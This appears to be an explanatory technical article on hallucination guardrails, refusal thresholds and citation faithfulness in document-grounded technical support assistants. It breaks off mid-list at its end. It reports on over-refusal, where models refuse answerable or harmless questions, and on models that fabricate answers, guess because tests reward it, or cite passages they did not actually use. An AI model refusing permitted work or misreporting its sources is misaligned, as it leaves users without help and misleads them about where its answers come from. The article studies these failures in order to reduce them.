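# Hallucination guardrails and output filtering in document-grounded technical support assistants

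## How a retrieval-grounded support assistant works and how its answers go wrong

A retrieval-grounded assistant answers questions by searching a document collection and having a language model write a reply from the results, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In technical support, the collection usually holds equipment manuals, knowledge-base articles and records of past tickets, and the users are customers, help-desk staff or technicians working on a machine. Because the model can write things that the documents do not support, developers add guardrails, which are rules and components that limit what reaches the user. Some act before the model writes anything, and others inspect the finished answer.

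### One question, from manual to reply

In this invented example, a technician wants to clear fault F12 on a pump controller running firmware 3.1. On 2.x firmware, holding RESET for five seconds clears the fault and leaves the pump in standby. On 3.1, the same press clears the fault and immediately restarts the pump, so the 3.1 procedure begins with isolating the motor.

Before the technician types anything, software splits each manual into passages, usually a few hundred words long, and stores them in an index. With each passage it typically stores an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Splitting can separate a table from its header row, or a warning from the step it belongs to. In the invented example, the 2.x manual names its firmware only on the title page, so the passage about F12 carries no version number. It reads: "Fault F12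 indicates loss of inlet flow. To clear it, hold RESET for five seconds. The pump stays in standby until the operator presses START." A developer can add a first guardrail here by recording product and version in separate fields beside each passage, so that the search can exclude passages for other versions, but the developer in this example did not.

When the question arrives, the retriever looks for passages whose embeddings lie close to that of the question. Many systems add a keyword search, because a code like F12 has to be matched exactly. This first search is fast but coarse and may return fifty candidates. A slower ranking model then scores each candidate against the question and keeps perhaps five. The 2.x passage ranks first. The 3.1 manual describes its procedure under "Loss of inlet flow" and gives the fault code only in a table at the back, so the right passage ranks too low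 to be kept. A second guardrail belongs at this point. If no passage reaches a minimum score, the assistant declines or asks the user a question instead of answering.

The software next builds the prompt, the full text that the model receives: standing instructions, the remaining passages and the technician's question. The instructions are the easiest guardrail to add, and they typically tell the model to answer only from the passages, cite them and say when the passages don't contain the answer. The model then writes its reply one piece at a time, choosing each piece according to how probable it is given the prompt and the reply so far. This procedure doesn't force the reply to agree with the passages, but developers can narrow the choices, for instance by having ordinary software copy a pressure or torque value directly from the source.

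The finished reply goes through two more guardrails before it is displayed. A grounding check compares the reply with the retrieved passages and returns a score or a verdict. An output filter uses that result to pass, block, trim or repair the reply, or to send it to a human support worker. In the example, the reply tells the technician to hold RESET for five seconds and adds that the pump will stay in standby. Both statements are in the passage, so the check passes them and the filter delivers the reply, but the pump starts when the technician presses the button.

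### Hallucinated, faithful, correct

A hallucination here is a claim that contradicts the retrieved passages or has no support in them. A claim is the smallest statement in an answer that a reader can judge on its own. If the assistant had told the technician to hold RESET for fifteen seconds, it would have contradicted the passage. If it had asked for "service code 4471", it would have added something that no passage mentions. Alansari and Luqman (2025) call the first kind intrinsic and the second extrinsic in their survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) turned the distinction into a labelling scheme in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. Their annotators marked every sentence of an answer as "Supported", "Contradicted", "Not Mentioned" or "Supplementary". "Contradicted" and "Not Mentioned" sentences count as unfaithful,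 and the rest as faithful.

A faithful answer is one whose every claim the retrieved passages support, and "grounded" means the same. A correct answer is true and applies to the user's equipment and situation, whatever the passages contain. The two properties vary independently, and the F12 passage can give rise to all four combinations:

| Claim in the reply | Does the passage support it? | Is it true of firmware 3.1? |
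|---|---|---|
| F12 indicates loss of inlet flow. | Yes | Yes |
| After the reset, the pump stays in standby until you press START. | Yes | No |
| Isolate the motor first, because the pump will restart by itself. | No | Yes |
| Enter service code 4471 to clear the fault. | No | No |

A grounding check covers only the question in the middle column. It would pass the standby claim, which could injure someone, and flag the advice to isolate the motor, which could prevent the injury.

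True but unsupported claims like this are common enough to matter. Alansari and Luqman point out that extrinsic hallucinations often contain accurate information from outside the source. In their example, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds a date for the manuscript that the reference text does not give. Such additions are still worth flagging because nobody can trace them to a document, and the process that produces a correct warning about restarting can also produce a service code that does not exist.

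### Why a model departs from the passages it has

An answer can contradict the retrieved passage partly because the model's earlier training on a large body of other text still influences which words are probable. If most of the controllers described in that text need a fifteen-second reset, "fifteen" remains a likely continuation even with "five" in the prompt.

Testing can also push models to answer when they are unsure. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) note in *The FACTS Leaderboard* that guessing is the best strategy whenever a test counts only correct answers. In their results on factual questions without documents, OpenAI's o3 left 1.9% of the questions unanswered and GPT-5 left 13.3%. GPT-5 was right more often when it did answer (64.3% against 58.2%), but o3 answered a larger share of all the questions correctly (57.0% against 55.7%). A developer choosing between the two by that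 overall share would pick the model that guesses more.

A model can still make up answers when it has documents to work from. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) generated documents from a database, so that the right answer to every question was known in advance, and included questions about entities or details that the documents did not contain. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered about 90% of the questions on single documents, but it also made up answers to 53% of the questions that had none. A model that is good at finding facts can evidently still be bad at noticing when one is missing, so a support assistant can do well in a demonstration built from answerable questions and still make up an answer when the manual doesn't contain one.

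Roig found that most models fabricated more answers as the prompt grew longer. GLM 4.6 was the most extreme case, fabricating answers to 7% of the unanswerable questions at 32,000 tokens, 14% at 128,000 and 70% at 200,000. Tokens are the word fragments that models process, and 32,000 of them come to roughly 24,000 English words. An assistant that sends five short passages stays far below these lengths, so the steep increases mainly concern systems that paste whole manuals into the prompt. Short prompts can still distract the model, for example when they include passages about several similar controllers, each with a different but plausible reset time.

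### How often current models do it

Roig's study, the largest of the recent measurements, tested 35 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). At 32,000 tokens, with each model at its most favourable setting, the best model fabricated answers to 1.19% of the unanswerable questions. The rate was 5 to 7% for most of the other leading models and about 25% for the median model. None of the 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens stayed below 10%.

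These percentages apply only to questions that the documents cannot answer. If one support question in ten is of that kind, the median model's 25% becomes 2.5% of all questions, not counting any errors on questions the documents can answer. Roig also tested the common advice to set the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero. In 53% of the combinations of model, prompt length and hardware, a higher temperature produced fewer fabrications.

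The newest figures for the closed models that many companies rent come from Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, a test by the technology-research site AIMultiple, updated in August 2026. It measures how well a model avoids inventing evidence when asked about a metric that does not exist in a long document. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%, while Claude Fable 5, run as an agent, scored 100%. The test has only 204 questions, so the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro amounts to about three of them. The gap to Opus 4.8 is too wide to be explained by the small number of questions.

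Longer answers give a model more chances to make errors, and scores on them are lower. FACTS Grounding, the document-based part of the benchmark by Cheng and colleagues at Google, gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that calls for a long reply. Two LLM judges (language models prompted to grade another model's answer) reject the whole reply if a single claim lacks support. In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, ahead of GPT-5 with 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus with 62.1%. All three vendors have released newer models since.

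Subtracting these scores from 100 does not give a hallucination rate, because replies that evade the request also count as failures, even when they are entirely faithful. Some of the shortfall also comes from the strictness of the judges. When Cheng and colleagues compared them with human raters on 320 replies, one judge rejected 17% of the replies that people had accepted as grounded, and the other rejected 27%.

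Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs a narrower test. A model summarises each of more than 7,700 articles, and Vectara's own detection model scores the summaries for hallucination. When the company introduced this version of the test, shortly after the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate of hallucinated summaries, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%, so models sold for their reasoning did worse on this test than a cheap one. The rate excludes refusals, and the ranking depends on a single automatic scorer. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that an LLM judge supplied with human-labelled examples of hallucination agreed with people notably more often than existing automatic methods.

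The numbers do not combine into one rate, because each test counts something different. FACTS Grounding and Vectara's test both instruct the model to keep to the supplied text; Vectara's prompt includes the sentence "Do not use your internal knowledge." The failures they record therefore occurred with the easiest guardrail to add, a prompt instruction, already in place.

### What these tests leave out of technical support

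All four tests measure whether an answer stays within its document, without checking whether the document is the right one. None of them includes a case where the model is given a 2.x procedure for a 3.1 controller. A model could score 100% on each test and still give the technician the wrong reset instruction, because that instruction is faithful to the 2.x document.

The tasks also differ from support work. Cheng and colleagues told their prompt writers to avoid anything that required expert knowledge or mathematical or logical reasoning, which excludes much fault diagnosis. Roig's documents come from templates, so they lack the cross-references and half-updated tables of a real manual. Vectara tests summaries, and a summary may leave out a step that is essential to a repair. Its collection does include technical writing. The company's example of a complex text comes from a processor's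 reference manual and explains how the states of numbered pins determine the order in which the device tries its boot modes. Vectara found consistently higher hallucination rates on complex texts than on simple ones, and generally higher rates on longer articles. Figures from a mixture of news, sport and manuals therefore probably understate how often a model will hallucinate when it works on manuals alone.

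Support answers are also unusually sensitive to small errors. A news summary can still be useful with a slightly wrong figure, but a torque setting, register address or command-line option is useless unless it is right. A value can be right for one firmware version and wrong for the next, even when the surrounding text is almost identical. The order of steps matters too. An answer can include "isolate the motor" and "hold RESET", both fully supported, and still be dangerous because they are in the wrong order. A check that evaluates each claim separately can miss this. None of the four tests gives more weight to a wrong digit in a shutdown procedure than to an unsupported adjective.

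Readers often act on an answer within seconds, and they asked because they did not know it themselves. The style of a fabricated answer does little to help them spot it. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests that were impossible or involved things that do not exist. When the largest models hallucinated, their replies included features of real documentation, such as a version number, a quotation from a vendor manual or a troubleshooting table. Among the three models that hallucinated least, 29% of hallucinated replies contained a hint that something was wrong, compared with 4% for the two oldest models.

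## When the assistant should decline, ask or hand over

Users often can't tell a made-up procedure from a real one, so the assistant needs a way to decide whether to answer. If it shouldn't, it can refuse to give a substantive answer. A refusal may include a clarifying question, such as "Which firmware is the controller running?" The assistant can also hand the conversation over to a human support worker.

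Developers mostly use three methods to make this decision: a minimum score for the retrieved passages, a separate check of whether the passages contain an answer, and an instruction in the prompt to refuse. Many systems combine them.

### A minimum retrieval score

The rule that needs the least computation reuses the similarity score the retriever has already computed for each passage. If the best score falls below a cut-off, say 0.7 on a scale that ends at 1, the assistant refuses without calling the language model. Developers usually choose the cut-off by running past questions through the retriever and comparing the scores of useful and useless passages, though they can also use statistical methods to set it so that a chosen share of the useful passages scores above it. They have to choose the cut-off again whenever they change the embedding model, because two embedding models can score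 the same pair of texts quite differently.

Some rule of this kind is necessary because a semantic search returns its nearest passages even when the collection has nothing on the subject. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, contrast this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it doesn't hold the requested page. A cut-off on relevance scores catches the most obvious cases. For example, if someone asks the pump assistant about a printer, every passage should score low.

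The rule is much weaker when the question is on topic. Similarity scores measure whether two texts are about the same thing, and a passage can discuss F12 and resets at length without giving the value the technician wants. If the technician asks how long the inlet must be dry before F12 appears, the 2.x passage will score high even though it doesn't give that time.

Chen, Hua and Xiao measured this gap with an even simpler score, the share of the question's words that occur in the passage. They paired questions that the passage answered with questions it didn't, and counted how often the answerable one scored higher, so 50% is chance. It scored higher in 99.3% of pairs when the unanswerable question was about something else, but in only 57.3% when people had written the unanswerable question about the same passage. Better measures of relevance help, but not enough. A method that scores relevance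 with a language model averaged 72.1% over six datasets, and 54.1% on the worst of them. People who open a pump assistant mostly ask about pumps, so most unanswerable questions in support are likely to be the harder kind, close to the passage's topic.

### Whether the passages suffice

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, replaced relevance with a stricter test, sufficiency. Passages are sufficient if they contain everything needed for a definitive and plausible answer. The answer may combine facts from several passages, but it may not depend on a guess. For example, a passage stating that Bob's mother was born in New York is not enough to answer where Bob was born. Passages that are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory are insufficient.

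The definition does not require the answer to be true. Joren and colleagues left out that requirement on purpose, because a deployed assistant has no reference answer to check against. The 2.x passage about F12 gives a complete instruction for clearing the fault, so a sufficiency check would probably pass it.

A language model can do the judging. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. A smaller model built for evaluation reached 88%. The cases came from general-knowledge datasets, and wiring tables or register maps may well be harder to judge.

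The same study shows why it is risky to leave the judgement to the model that writes the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 84.1% of the questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusal rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of that drop is appropriate, since the passages made many of the questions answerable. But when the passages were insufficient, the models still tended to give a wrong answer more often than they refused.

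Refusing whenever the passages fall short would lose some correct answers, because the models Joren and colleagues tested got 35 to 62% of such questions right by remembering, inferring or guessing. They therefore used a simple statistical model to predict hallucinations from both the sufficiency verdict and the model's own estimate that it was right, and had the model refuse when the combined score was too low. Among the questions the models answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2 to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. In technical support there is less reason to keep those extra answers, because nobody can trace them to the manual.

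Asking a large model to judge every question adds cost and delay. Chen, Hua and Xiao built a lighter judge, RINSE, which takes a median of 36.5 milliseconds on one graphics processor and adds up three scores:

- Software cuts the question into short overlapping pieces and finds the passage that best covers each one, so that a part of the question with no support lowers the score.
- A small reading-comprehension model looks for an answer in each passage and compares its best candidate with the option "no answer".
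- A language model with 1.5 billion parameters reads the question and the top five passages together, and the software compares its internal state with a pattern learned from sufficient and insufficient examples.

RINSE ranked the sufficient passages higher in 83.7% of pairs. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, scored 78.4% when asked directly whether the passages were sufficient. The comparison somewhat favors RINSE, because GPT-6 Luna could only answer yes or no, and a pair counted as half right when it gave the same answer for both members.

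A check of this kind runs between retrieval and writing, but some newer assistants no longer separate the two steps. They search, read, answer part of the question and search again. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that groups can host themselves and that uses a quote-or-abstain rule instead. Under this rule, the component that reads the documents may answer only after it quotes a supporting sentence.

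### An instruction to refuse

Adding "If the passages don't contain the answer, say so" to the prompt takes almost no effort, but it does not do very much on its own. Chen, Hua and Xiao told 12 open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the 300 questions whose passages were insufficient. They also refused up to 29.7% of the 300 questions whose passages were sufficient. Phi-4, which answered the fewest questions it should have refused, wrongly refused 18.3% of the questions with sufficient passages.

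Those models are fairly small, but newer or larger ones aren't reliably better at this. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about features added to the game *Minecraft* after the date of the supplied documentation. A support assistant is in the same position when a customer asks about an accessory released after the manual. On average, the models acknowledged lacking the answer to 56.4% of these questions when given five passages from a single search, and 17.1% when given none. Neither model size nor release date was significantly associated with that rate, although larger models answered the answerable questions more accurately.

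Retrieval seems to have opposite effects in the two studies partly because Joren and colleagues' percentages cover all questions, including those the passages made answerable, while Thakur and colleagues count only questions that should have been refused.

Many of the failures in *DeclineCraft* were denials. When asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B replied that the item didn't exist and so gave none. The game's wiki had documented the item in July 2025, after the cut-off. A support assistant would make the same error if it told a technician that fault code F31 doesn't exist because the indexed manual is older than the code. A technician looking at F31 on the display will recognize the mistake, but other software that consumes the answer may not detect it.

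When Thakur and colleagues let the models request up to two further rounds of retrieval, the rate of correct refusals fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case GPT-OSS 120B first refused a question about an unfamiliar creature, then found a passage about a similar one and answered from that. Rewriting the query and re-ranking the results, two common ways to improve retrieval, together lowered the rate of correct refusals for all 12 models tested. A developer who upgrades the search should therefore measure refusals again, even if the retrieved passages look better.

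Training a model to refuse can lead it to decline more unanswerable questions, but also many answerable ones. Trust-Align 3B, which was trained for this purpose, refused 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, against 35.7% for the model it was built on, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

### How sure is sure enough

How cautious an assistant should be depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that a right answer is worth *b* to the user, a wrong answer does harm *h*, and a refusal counts as zero. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected value of giving it is

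*pb* − (1 − *p*)*h*.

Answering is better than refusing when this is greater than zero. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*b* + *h*) > *h*, so the assistant should answer only if

*p* > *h* / (*h* + *b*).

When a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong reset instruction does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, that threshold rises to 19/20, or 95%.

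*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to test design. A test should award one point for a right answer and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong one, so that answering is worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*. A threshold of 95% requires a deduction of 19 points. With no deduction, the threshold is zero and every guess is worthwhile.

One assistant may need several thresholds, because a wrong isolation step can injure someone, whereas a wrong part number for a filter leads to a returned parcel. It makes sense to set *h* by type of question and be strictest about shutdowns, live voltage and firmware updates.

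The formula can also show whether a refusal check is worth installing. When Chen, Hua and Xiao placed RINSE in front of their 12 models, the rate of answering from insufficient passages fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the rate from sufficient passages also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%. If one question in ten has insufficient passages, the check prevents about 12 unsupported answers and blocks about 70 supported ones per 1,000 questions. If the unsupported answers are all wrong and the supported ones all right, the check is worth installing when a wrong answer does more than about 5.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. The check is well worth having for the reset instruction but hard to justify for the filter.

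Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, scored three commercial products this way. They deducted four points for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 80%. Each product answered 1,000 factual questions three times from the same 1,000 documents. The documents did not contain the answers to 18 of the questions, and any attempt to answer those counted as wrong, even if it was factually correct.

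| Product | Correct answers, all questions | Refusals | Score with four-point penalty | Unanswerable questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini RAG | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.793 | 98.1% |
| OpenAI RAG | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.862 | 22.2% |
| CustomGPT.ai RAG | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.767 | 16.7% |

Gemini ranks first when only correct answers count, but OpenAI moves ahead of it with the penalty. The products were about equally accurate when they did answer, at 97.0 to 98.0%, so the important difference is how readily they answer without support. Gemini and OpenAI both had an instruction to decline when the documents lacked the answer. CustomGPT.ai declined most often, even though it had no such instruction because of a platform limitation.

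All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product came last on the penalised score. Eighteen unanswerable questions are too few to distinguish it from OpenAI's product in the last column, but the gap to Gemini is far too large to be due to chance. The Gemini product ran on one of Google's lighter Flash models, so the result may not apply to Google's larger models.

### Recognising what is wrong with the passages

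Missing information is only one reason to refuse. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six kinds of flaw, and in support work each calls for a different reply. The examples below are invented.

| Flaw | Example with the pump controller | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Reset" could mean the button or a menu command. | Ask which one the user means. |
| Contradiction | One passage gives five seconds, another fifteen. | Show the conflict or hand over. |
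| Missing information | No passage gives the reset time. | State what is missing. |
| False premise | The user asks about a reset lever that the controller doesn't have. | Correct the premise. |
| Wrong level of detail | The user wants the average flow for the whole range, but the passages cover two models. | Give the two figures and explain the gap. |
| Request for opinion or prediction | The user asks which controller will feel nicer to use, and the passages list only dimensions. | Give the facts and leave the choice to the user. |

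The researchers began with questions that leading models could answer and used 176 methods to introduce these flaws into the question or the passages, at three levels of severity. The mildest flaws should not stop a competent model from answering, so they help identify models that refuse too easily. The resulting test has 1,600 cases with a single document and 1,506 with several. The researchers tested more than 30 models, each of which could either answer or return a code giving the reason for refusal.

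Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy with single documents, at 73.0%, but dropped to 36.1% with several documents, where DeepSeek-R1 was highest at 47.4%. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also named the right flaw, and many models detected a problem but misclassified it as missing information. That error is tolerable in an assistant that only has to block bad answers, but not in one that must choose between asking a question and correcting a premise.

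The rate of missed refusals can be misleading on its own. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases that called for a refusal, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. Across the models, those that missed fewer refusals tended to refuse more questions unnecessarily. Giving Claude 4 Sonnet more room to reason improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

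The results also make it hard to apply a 95% threshold to a model's own confidence. When Muhamed and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence, the models chose the highest rating in more than 73% of cases, and their accuracy at that rating was between 40% and 69%. A developer would first have to check the ratings against labelled support questions to find out how accurate the model is when it gives its highest rating.

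In a related test, *HopRefusalBench*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave ten newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, 889 unanswerable questions that required several steps of reasoning. The models could search a copy of Wikipedia up to eight times. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, declined or challenged the question for the right reason in 42.9% of cases. GPT-5.4 did so in 25.2%, and in 72.7% it answered as if nothing were wrong. These figures are not directly comparable with those from *RefusalBench*, because Xie and colleagues did not instruct the models to refuse and switched off their extended reasoning. They are closer to what happens when a developer connects a model to a search tool and adds nothing else.

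The models in this test had difficulty refusing at all, but when they did refuse, they gave the right reason 84.7% to 98.4% of the time. Access to search made nine of the ten models worse, and it replaced between 20.4% and 67.3% of the refusals that had been correct without search with other responses.

### When a passage supports the wrong answer

Both a sufficiency check and an instruction to refuse look for missing evidence, and a misleading passage isn't missing anything. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested how much this matters with a benchmark called GRAB-RAG. It presents the same questions under four conditions:

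- With supportive evidence, all five passages contain the answer.
- With degraded evidence, three passages contain it and two are related but useless.
- With missing evidence, all five are related but useless.
- With misleading evidence, one passage supports a wrong answer and the other four are useless.

Setiawan made the misleading passage by replacing the answer in a correct one with another of the same type, for example one singer's name with another's. The altered passage still reads well and matches the question.

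In the test, three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, were told to refuse if the passages did not contain enough information. They answered 1% or less of the questions when evidence was missing, but 41.6% when a passage was misleading, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Asking the models to reason about the evidence first lowered the 41.6% answer rate only to 37.8%.

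A conflict check worked better. It runs the model twice and compares the results:

1. The model answers from the passages, under the same instruction to refuse. If it refuses, the process ends there.
2. The model answers the question again without any passages and rates its confidence from 0 to 100.
3. If this second attempt is a refusal or has a confidence below 50, the assistant keeps the answer from the passages.
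4. Otherwise, software compares the wording of the two answers. The assistant delivers the first if they largely agree and refuses if they don't.

This check cut the rate of answers to misleading evidence to 13.3%, but it also made the assistant impractical for ordinary use. With five good passages, the models had answered 79.3% of the questions without the check and answered only 33.4% with it. They refused about half of the questions they had answered correctly before. Some of the loss comes from step 4, since two correct answers in different words can look like a conflict. Setiawan also tried a model trained to judge whether one text contradicts another. That version let through 14.0% of the misleading cases and answered 54.7% of the questions with good passages. It still failed when the model's memory and the bad passage contained the same wrong answer.

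A further problem for support is that the check relies on what the model learned in training, and most models have seen little of a company's internal documentation. If the model has learned nothing about the pump, step 3 accepts the passage. This happened with one combination of model and dataset, where the model refused 95% of the questions when it had no passages, and the check reduced its misleading answers only from 13.6% to 13.0%. If the model has learned something about the pump, it may be the older 2.x procedure, which would agree with the wrong passage. Setiawan presents the check as a diagnostic tool and doesn't recommend deploying it. Larger models may behave differently, but the study did not include any.

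### Asking which model and which firmware

The assistant should ask which version of the product the user has when the passages hold an answer for each version and the user hasn't specified one. Models seldom ask this unprompted. In *HopRefusalBench*, ten models correctly handled only 1.2 to 11.6% of the questions that left out necessary details. There were only 86 questions of this kind, but all ten models did worst on them. Xie and colleagues suggest that models tend to fill in a plausible missing detail and continue.

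Ordinary software can make much of this decision if each passage is labelled with its product and version. When the best passages for "How do I clear F12?" include both 2.x and 3.1 labels, and the user has mentioned neither, the software can have the assistant ask for the firmware version before the model answers, then repeat the search filtered by that version. The best question is the one whose answer rules out the most passages. It should also tell the user where to look, for instance on the start-up screen, because many people won't know their firmware version offhand.

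The assistant should ask a question only when the answer could change its response. In the F12 example, the technician had already given the version, but the passage had no version label, so asking the technician again wouldn't help. The assistant should look for a passage labelled 3.1 and, if there isn't one, tell the technician that it can't confirm the procedure for that version. If the reset is identical on every version, a question about firmware only slows the technician down.

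### Handing over to a person

Some conversations should go to a person even if the assistant could produce an answer. Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Helping Customers in Distress*, describe an assistant at the British bank NatWest that sorts customer reports into fraud, scams and disputed payments. It asks questions over several turns until it can classify the case, and it can return "inconclusive" if the case is unclear. A separate component, also built on a language model, checks for reasons to end the automated chat, such as a customer wanting to stop or showing signs of vulnerability. It then directs the customer to a more suitable route, for example a specialist team's phone line.

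Across the main handover situations, more than 90% of this component's handovers were appropriate (precision), and it caught more than 90% of the conversations that needed one (recall). Atreya and colleagues measured this with a prepared set of trigger phrases, and real customers may express distress less clearly. Precision also depends on how often a handover is needed. For example, a detector might catch 90% of the conversations that need a person and wrongly interrupt 2% of the rest. If half of the test conversations need a person, about 98% of its handovers are appropriate. If only one in twenty does, as might happen in service, about 70% are appropriate.

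A technical support desk needs its own triggers for handing a conversation to a person. The assistant should hand over when the user asks for a person or mentions injury, smoke, a gas leak or exposed voltage. It should also hand over when the user has tried the suggested fix twice, when it has already refused the same question, or when the retrieved passages contradict each other on a safety-critical value. Simple rules can detect several of these triggers, and it is safer to let a rule force the handover than to let the model override it. The human worker should receive the equipment model, the firmware version, the steps already taken and the retrieved passages so that the user doesn't have to start again.

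### The harm of refusing too often

The threshold formula gave a refusal a value of zero, which often understates the harm it does. When the assistant declines, a technician with a stopped production line may try the reset from memory or follow a forum post about another controller. Refusing is riskier still when it leaves them halfway through a procedure. If a refusal does harm *c*, the assistant should answer when *p* > (*h* − *c*) / (*h* + *b*). With *h* = 19*b* and *c* = 4*b*, the threshold falls from 95% to 75%. A quick handover raises the threshold instead, to 97.5% if reaching a person is worth half as much as a right answer. The assistant can therefore be stricter when the support desk is open than when it is closed.

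Refusals also use up staff time if each one becomes a handover. An assistant that refused 60% of answerable questions, as GPT-4o did in *RefusalBench*, would send most of its work back to the people it was meant to relieve. An assistant can also refuse when it has already retrieved the answer. In pilot runs of their comparison, Do Rosario and colleagues found that such refusals made up one third of the failures of CustomGPT.ai's product. A team that reviews only wrong answers would miss them, so it needs to review a sample of refusals too.

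Safety training adds a different kind of needless refusal. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, paired harmless questions with passages that in many cases included harmful text, such as instructions for a crime. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, while Qwen1.5 7B refused 4.7%. Llama refused most often on chemical topics, and more often as the number of harmful passages grew. Ordinary equipment support should see lower rates, because a manual's warning about toxic gas is much milder than the test passages. A security product's knowledge base is closer to them, since it may contain working attack code. The two models differ enough to justify testing several on the actual documents before choosing one.

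A refusal can also help the user work out which document to look for and what not to do in the meantime. The assistant could tell the F12 technician that it found a reset procedure with no firmware version attached, that it can't confirm the procedure for 3.1, and that the technician should not press RESET until someone has checked. It could then link to the passage and offer a handover.

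## Tying the wording of an answer to the documents

Once the assistant has decided to answer, the developer can still limit what the model writes. The loosest rule tells the model to use only the passages, and the strictest doesn't let it write any prose. For the F12 question, with the 2.x passage as passage 1, the rules would produce something like this:

| Rule | What the model produces |
|---|---|
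| Instruction to use only the passages | Hold the reset button for about five seconds. |
| A citation for each sentence | Hold RESET for five seconds (passage 1). |
| Verbatim quotation | The same sentence and citation, plus the words "hold RESET for five seconds" copied from passage 1 |
| Extraction only | Passage 1, words 11 to 15. Software copies the words. |
| Closed list | Procedure 7. Software displays the documented procedure with that number. |

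All five methods tie the answer to whatever the retriever supplied, so none of them corrects the firmware mistake. They differ in how much hallucination they allow, and the instruction allows the most.

### A citation for each sentence

A citation shows the reader where to look and gives software a specific passage to compare with the sentence. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, for example, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) told the model to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They also gave it the usual instructions to keep to the passages and to admit when the passages lack the answer.

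Software can easily confirm that a cited passage exists, but the passage may not support the sentence that cites it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document about Berlin's nightlife, which contains the city's name but not the fact that it is the capital. A passage may also support only part of a sentence. If the assistant writes "Hold RESET for five seconds and then clean the inlet filter" and cites passage 1, which supports only the first step, the citation appears to cover both. Deciding whether a passage supports a sentence takes a person or a trained model.

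A citation can also point to a supporting passage that the model did not use. A model that learned about Berlin in training can write the answer from memory and then cite a passage that agrees with it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also influenced what the model wrote. If a model writes an answer entirely from memory, its citations are unfaithful even when the passages support every claim and the answer itself counts as faithful. Some systems write the answer first and then search for passages to cite, so their citations cannot show where the answer came from.

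An answer written from the model's memory does the technician no harm as long as that memory agrees with the manual. But if a new edition raises the reset time from five seconds to eight, the model may still write "five" and cite the passage that now gives eight. A developer can test for this by changing a value in a passage and checking whether the answer changes too.

Wallat and colleagues ran a different test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for answering questions from documents. They took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, appended it to another passage and asked the question again. When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if that passage was random, and 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited.

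Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, and added control runs without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers appended four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, even though the Ledger article was still in the prompt. On three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, the citation moved to a previously uncited passage for 9.1 to 14.8% of the sentences. On a fourth set, based on other web pages, it moved for 2.9%. Three models that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly with rewards for correct answers, did no better.

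The control runs show how easy it is to overstate the problem. When the researchers planted the words in a passage that the model already cited for another sentence, the model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79 to 90% of the time, but it had cited all of those passages without the planted words too.

The model may also have moved some citations to the cartoon summary just because the summary now contained the words and the model was following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and have not checked cases by hand. The test is better evidence that citations follow matching words than that the model answered from memory. Citations that follow matching words are still a concern for manuals, where the passages for two firmware versions may share nearly all their wording.

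### Quotations and values that software can check

If the model has to copy its evidence word for word, as under MuninAI's quote-or-abstain rule, ordinary software can check part of the answer. The model returns each sentence with a passage number and a quotation, and the software then works through these steps:

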